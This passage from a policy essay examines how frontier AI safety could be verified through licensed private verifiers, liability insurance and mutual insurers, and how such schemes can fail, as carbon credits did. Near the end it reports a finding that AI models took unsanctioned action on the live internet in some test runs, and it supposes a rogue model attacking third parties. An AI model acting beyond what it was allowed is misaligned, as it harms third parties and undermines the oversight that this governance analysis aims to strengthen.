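The accord doesn't create a certificate, so there is nothing to revoke if an audit goes badly. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the commitments "morally binding". According to the accord, lawmakers may eventually turn the commitments into law. Trump also told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

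The White House accord leaves oversight to each company's own board, but a voluntary agreement can have stronger enforcement. Clark and Hadfield describe the accord on fire and building safety that European clothing retailers signed in response to the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh. Outside arbitrators could enforce it, and its governing board included trade unions and had a chair from the UN's labour agency.

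### The case for private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs argue that governments don't understand the most capable AI systems well enough to write good rules for them. Money is part of the problem. Clark and Hadfield noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent US$16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about US$6 billion. A private verifier could use its fees to pay specialists whom a government agency might struggle to hire.

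Expertise is also short outside government. One of Ball's readers objected that no existing safety assessment was good enough to support certification. Ball agreed that this was still true, though much less so than a year earlier, and expected the methods to improve before any certification system could start. Until they do, verifiers may be able to confirm that a company followed its plan but not that the plan works.

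Speed is another argument for licensing private verifiers. King favours this over writing detailed technical standards into law because both AI and the best safety practices keep changing. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company that has turned to ISO and IEC standards, told CEPA that "rigid, prescriptive regimes like the EU AI Act" struggle to keep up. The EU has postponed some of the Act's most demanding duties until 2027 and 2028. But private standard-setters can be slow too. ISO and IEC issued a standard in 2023 but did not publish requirements for its certifiers until 2025. An IVO that can change its own tests without waiting for an international committee should be faster.

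Fathom emphasises competition most. In a statement it published when the FRONTIER Act came out, it argued that verifiers should compete to improve their methods and that the government should be able to revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". Competition could well produce better and cheaper tests if developers want to find dangerous faults before release. But a developer that mainly wants legal protection or permission to operate has less reason to pay for a demanding test, so the result would depend heavily on how closely the government supervised the verifiers.

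Ball also saw competition as a protection against any one group imposing its views through safety standards, but admitted it was imperfect. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that governments need private expertise but proposes obtaining it by requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

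## Where the same faults could arise in AI safety certificates

Hardly anyone has certified an AI model as safe yet, so researchers can't count false certificates the way they counted surplus carbon credits. The debate about how AI certificates might fail relies on examples from other industries instead, and much of it is about who hires the verifier.

### Who should hire the verifier

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in AI Frontiers against letting developers choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can compare verifiers will find the most lenient one. He cites the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis competed for business from the issuers whose securities they rated. Weil thinks a shield from lawsuits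 would make things worse, because a developer that could be held liable has a reason to reduce any risk it can reduce cheaply, while a shielded developer only has to meet the requirements for the shield.

Supporters of IVOs expect the government to deter leniency by revoking the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil doubts this, because officials would need enough expertise to check the verifiers' judgements, and a government with that much expertise would have little reason to use private verifiers. His objection is a bit overstated, since repeating a sample of tests takes fewer specialists than running all of them, and re-checks were part of the package that reduced false reports in Gujarat. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act would ask verifiers to judge whether a developer's plan for controlling catastrophic risk is "adequate", and officials can't settle that by repeating tests.

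The supporters' favourite example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil points out that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and that it earned its reputation while it answered to them. Having manufacturers pay does little harm today because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, so buyers want a strict test. Buyers of an AI model may have less reason to want one, because a rogue model might attack a company that never bought it.

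### Whether insurers can price the risk

Under Weil's alternative, developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would take over the verifier's job. The insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. It could inspect the developer itself or hire an independent firm, and it could require the developer to fix a fault to stay covered. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay, and it could do both without knowing which models are safe.

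The incentive works well for harms that are reasonably likely. For example, a hypothetical developer might have US$300 million of cover and a 2 percent chance each year of a claim for the full amount. Its insurer should expect to pay an average of US$6 million a year. If the insurer wrongly puts the chance at 1 percent and charges US$3 million a year, it will lose about US$3 million a year on average, so it has a good reason to inspect carefully.

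A disaster that would cost US$1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year would add US$100 million a year to the expected harm. It would add only US$30,000 to the insurer's expected share, because the insurer never pays more than US$300 million, so the premium would barely reflect the greater danger. Weil concedes that an insurer facing such extreme risks would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The essay therefore also calls for insurers to disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and for public oversight of the risks that premiums miss. Weil still expects some benefit from insurance, since tighter security and better containment reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harm.

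Even for the smaller harms, an insurer may go years before losing money on a pricing mistake. The insurer that charges half the right price has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. By then it may have taken many customers from more careful rivals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that competing insurers may deliberately underprice a new risk to win customers and gather data. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so this warning runs somewhat against the company's interest.

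Insurers have a mixed record with rare disasters. Trout looked at cover for cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concluded that insurers do a fairly good job of pricing dangers they have thought about, even with little data. They do badly with dangers that nobody foresaw. The September 11 attacks and the long COVID-19 lockdowns caused them ruinous losses, although governments hadn't foreseen them either.

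Imagining disasters in advance is therefore worthwhile. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Weil adds that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had losses to learn from. However, insurers offered nuclear cover only after the government stepped in to support it, which weakens that example.

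For now, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has up to US$300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle one copyright dispute. Insurers fear that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. They also can't see how their customers use AI, and they can't test the powerful models that developers share only with approved users.

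So insurers need verifiers too. CSIS recommends licensing IVOs to give insurers reliable information, so the two proposals are more complementary than competing. Having the insurer hire the verifier is an improvement, provided the insurer would lose money by accepting a careless report. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS cites, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, and routinely reimbursed ransoms.

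### Pooling the larger losses

Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few of them might offer a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for 6 to 10 percent of the limit. The market would probably fail much beyond US$500 million. Trout would require at least US$2 billion of cover and have the leading developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

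*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that a mutual insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains the appeal of pooling with the example of fire. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house protected. A related proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make all developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, which would give each a reason to watch the others.

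Developers in a mutual would control the firm that checks them, rather than just hire it, but five members would have to help pay for the sixth member's carelessness. This gives them a reason to be strict with one another, though not necessarily to hold the whole group to a high standard. Courts usually decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout acknowledges that a sole insurer could therefore save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low, and would prefer a rule under which developers pay for the harm they cause even when they weren't negligent.

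Investors could take on some of the larger losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds that pay a high return but absorb losses if a defined AI disaster happens. But Trout (2024) observes that even governments couldn't pay for existential harm, so the threat of having to pay can't deter it.

### Assigning verifiers when there are six clients

A central fund could pay the verifiers and assign them to developers, as in the Gujarat experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests leading models, so the paper overstates the problem when it says that safety claims now rely entirely on tests by developers or firms they select.

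The Gujarat trial of random assignment covered 473 factories. By contrast, only six companies signed the White House accord, and Connecticut will approve at most five verifiers. Nobody has tried random assignment on such a small scale, but some of its effects are easy to predict.

The lottery would keep its main advantage, since being lenient would not improve a verifier's chance of being assigned the same developer again. With four verifiers, that chance is one in four. But each contributor to a fund of six would have more influence than any single factory had in Gujarat. If three contributors complained about the strictest verifier, the fund's managers might well find a reason to drop it.

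Paying auditors for accuracy would also work less well. With six AI audits a year, re-checking a random fifth, as in Gujarat, would mean re-checking about one, and a bonus based on one re-check would depend mostly on luck. The fund could afford to repeat at least the main tests in all six audits, since developers of this size can easily cover the cost. Finding a second team would be harder, because its members would come from the same small group of specialists as the first.

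Those specialists may depend on developers in ways that a central fund doesn't address. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules overlook recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A developer can also hint that a harsh report will end the evaluator's access to future models. A ban on joining a developer soon after auditing it would deal with the job offers, but might drive away some of the few qualified people.

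### Claims that depend on a comparison

Suppose a verifier certifies that a model helped with a simulated cyberattack in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. This claim needs no counterfactual, and another verifier with access to the model can repeat the test, but it might still be the wrong test. GCRI's *AI Certification*, which summarises a 2021 paper, notes more generally that a certificate is only valuable if it certifies the right thing.

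A claim that a safety measure reduced risk depends on what the risk would have been without it. This is easier to test for AI than for forests, because a verifier can run the same model with and without a safeguard, but can't observe the same forest both with and without protection. If the model helps with 200 of 1,000 harmful requests without the safeguard and 20 with it, the safeguard prevented 90 percent of the harmful help in that test. Its effect outside the test is less certain, because some of the people it stops will rephrase their requests and others will move to another company's model, which is a form of leakage.

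The hardest claim to verify is that a model adds little risk beyond what is already available. Some developers have built this reasoning into their safety frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set its critical threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that helped no more than existing tools might stay below it. Companies revise these documents, so a verifier would have to check which version applied.

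In a hypothetical test, volunteers attempt a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon, and 24 percent of those using a new model succeed. The verifier will approve the model if it adds no more than 5 percentage points to the success rate, so approval depends on what the 24 percent is compared with.

| Comparison | Success rate without the new model | Added by the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
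| Textbooks and search engines | 5% | 19 points | Fails |
| A two-year-old public model | 12% | 12 points | Fails |
| A rival's latest model | 22% | 2 points | Passes |

The model is equally dangerous in all three rows. An AI developer who can choose the comparison is much like a forest developer who could choose the reference area. Nobody has measured how often AI developers pick a flattering comparison, but forest developers tended to choose the methods that gave them higher figures.

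Comparing each model with the latest rival also lets the risk rise gradually. If textbooks and search engines give a success rate of 5 percent and five developers in turn release models that each add 4 percentage points, every release passes, even though the success rate ends up at 25 percent. Under a fixed limit of 10 percent, the second model would have failed.

There is a fair argument for looking at added risk, because holding back a new model protects few people if anyone can download a rival model that gives the same help. The argument is weaker when the rival model runs only on its developer's servers, because that developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded copy. A verifier could allow comparisons only with models that people can already download, and publish the total success rate beside the increase. Having someone other than the developer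 set the comparison before the test would also help, and Verra's new forest method does roughly this with baselines.

### Paying for what developers already do

A certificate can be accurate and still change nothing, as happened when palm oil growers certified plantations that had little forest left. The equivalent in AI would be a certificate for tests, documents and committees that a developer already had. Trout comes closest to making this argument about AI, but is discussing insurance rather than certification. Trout argues that a law requiring only about US$100 million of cover, and allowing insurers to exclude catastrophes, would do little, if anything, to increase welfare. OpenAI reportedly has more cover than that already. Trout favours a US$2 billion requirement partly because no existing insurance policy comes close to meeting it.

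A certificate for existing practices can still be useful to customers who want to know which developers have them. The problem is greater when the certificate also brings legal protection, because it then takes rights away from people, which the palm oil label did not do. For example, four of ten developers might already run all the tests that a new certificate requires. Those four apply because it costs them almost nothing, and the other six stay out. Nobody runs any more tests than before, but people whom the four companies harm now find it harder to win compensation.

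Officials could guard against this by recording what each developer does before certification starts and later checking what changed. They could also raise the requirements above what most applicants already do, but stricter rules would give the least careful developers more reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

### Shopping among licensed verifiers

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes a system in which licensed verifiers would compete, and the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate entities. This separation would remove one of the carbon market's faults, because a government that sets the standard earns nothing from issuing more certificates. But the developer could still choose the tester.

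An essay in Fortune (2026) defends licensed verifiers by pointing to aircraft, drugs and company accounts, where the maker doesn't have the final say. But these arrangements are quite different, since a government agency decides whether to approve a drug, while a public company chooses and pays its auditor. Aircraft are also an awkward example, because Clark and Hadfield treated Boeing's 737 MAX as a case in which relying on a private company had gone badly.

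Shopping around for a verifier can defeat certification even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20 percent chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake. A developer that can approach only one has a 20 percent chance of getting a certificate it doesn't deserve. If it can try all five in turn and keep the failures secret, its chance rises to 67 percent, assuming the verifiers' mistakes are independent.

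Licensing could prevent much of this. A regulator could make developers register each assessment before it begins, and make verifiers report their findings to it whether or not the model passed. It could also require a minimum set of tests and bar developers from switching verifiers during an assessment. These rules are easy to enforce because they don't require officials to judge the science. But they wouldn't stop a developer from learning over several years which verifier is the most lenient, and choosing that one from the start.

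Experience with Fair Trade, which labels goods from farmers who get better terms, also counts against having many competing schemes. Someone who had written a report on the Fair Trade movement described this experience in a comment on *Beware safety-washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety a high priority. The commenter said that major companies' involvement seemed to have weakened standards and multiplied weak schemes. They recommended keeping the number of schemes low and thought that flexible standards were especially vulnerable to pressure. They also called this weak evidence for AI and thought that developers still had to be involved in safety decisions, which seems right.

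Trout similarly argues that insurers with a monopoly tend to invest more in preventing losses, because an insurer that pays for safety research or inspections in a competitive market may lose the client to a rival that spent nothing on them. Verifiers that pay to develop better tests could lose clients in the same way. A government could fund shared tests and let verifiers compete on how well and how cheaply they carry them out.

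It may also be too early for voluntary certificates. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, cybersecurity, nuclear safety and sustainability. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because it needs standards to certify against. ISO/IEC 42001 has come out since then, but it doesn't settle how safe a model must be. If verifiers compete before that is settled, they will compete partly on how they define safety.

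The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. CDEI suggests involving the people affected by an AI system in designing the certification scheme. This might help because they gain nothing from lenient certification. CDEI also found that companies with little interest in certification may join only if the law requires it.

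### Where the comparison with forests breaks down

Anyone with satellite images can check whether people have cleared a forest, and much of the evidence against forest credits came from outsiders who needed nobody's permission. Outsiders can also test a released AI model by using it, and they can examine a downloadable one more thoroughly. But they need the AI developer's consent to examine an unreleased model or the records of how staff use it, so a false AI certificate could last much longer than a false carbon credit. This makes a legal right of access at least as important as who pays the verifier. Such a right would also weaken the threat that Bak-Coleman describes.

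Buyers of AI are often better informed than shoppers buying tinned tuna. A bank, for example, can employ engineers to test an AI model before buying it. In Lerner and Tirole's model, informed buyers limit how lenient a certifier can be. But CSIS reports that large customers routinely accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few developers to choose from. A bank would also test mainly for mistakes that could cost it money, and would have little reason to find out whether the same AI model would help a stranger make a weapon.

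People may also find it harder to agree on what counts as a failure in AI safety. Another commenter on *Beware safety-washing* argued that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Accusations of safety-washing could then be used against anyone with a different view of the right approach. The forest disputes show that carbon is less clear-cut than this suggests, but the people in those disputes agreed on what a tonne was.

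The worst AI harms would be rare and possibly irreversible. Someone who discovers surplus carbon credits can try to buy replacements, but no such remedy exists for a pandemic. Verifiers can, however, count smaller failures. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, based on the catastrophe that almost happened, so that developers pay for some of the risk before a disaster occurs. Aviation and nuclear power are somewhat encouraging examples, since CDEI notes that accidents are extremely rare in both under strict government rules.

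AI systems also change much faster than forests. A developer may update a model several times before an auditor finishes a report. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a model changes every month, an annual certificate describes the current version for only one month out of twelve. Weil proposes insuring the developer instead of the model, and reassessing the developer after a major change such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights. Small updates would go ahead under ordinary monitoring, so someone would have to decide which changes count as small.

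According to CDEI, more detailed certificates are likely to go out of date sooner. GCRI suggests that certificates can stay relevant longer if they focus on people and institutions, which change less than the technology does. This is an argument for management certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, despite their limits.
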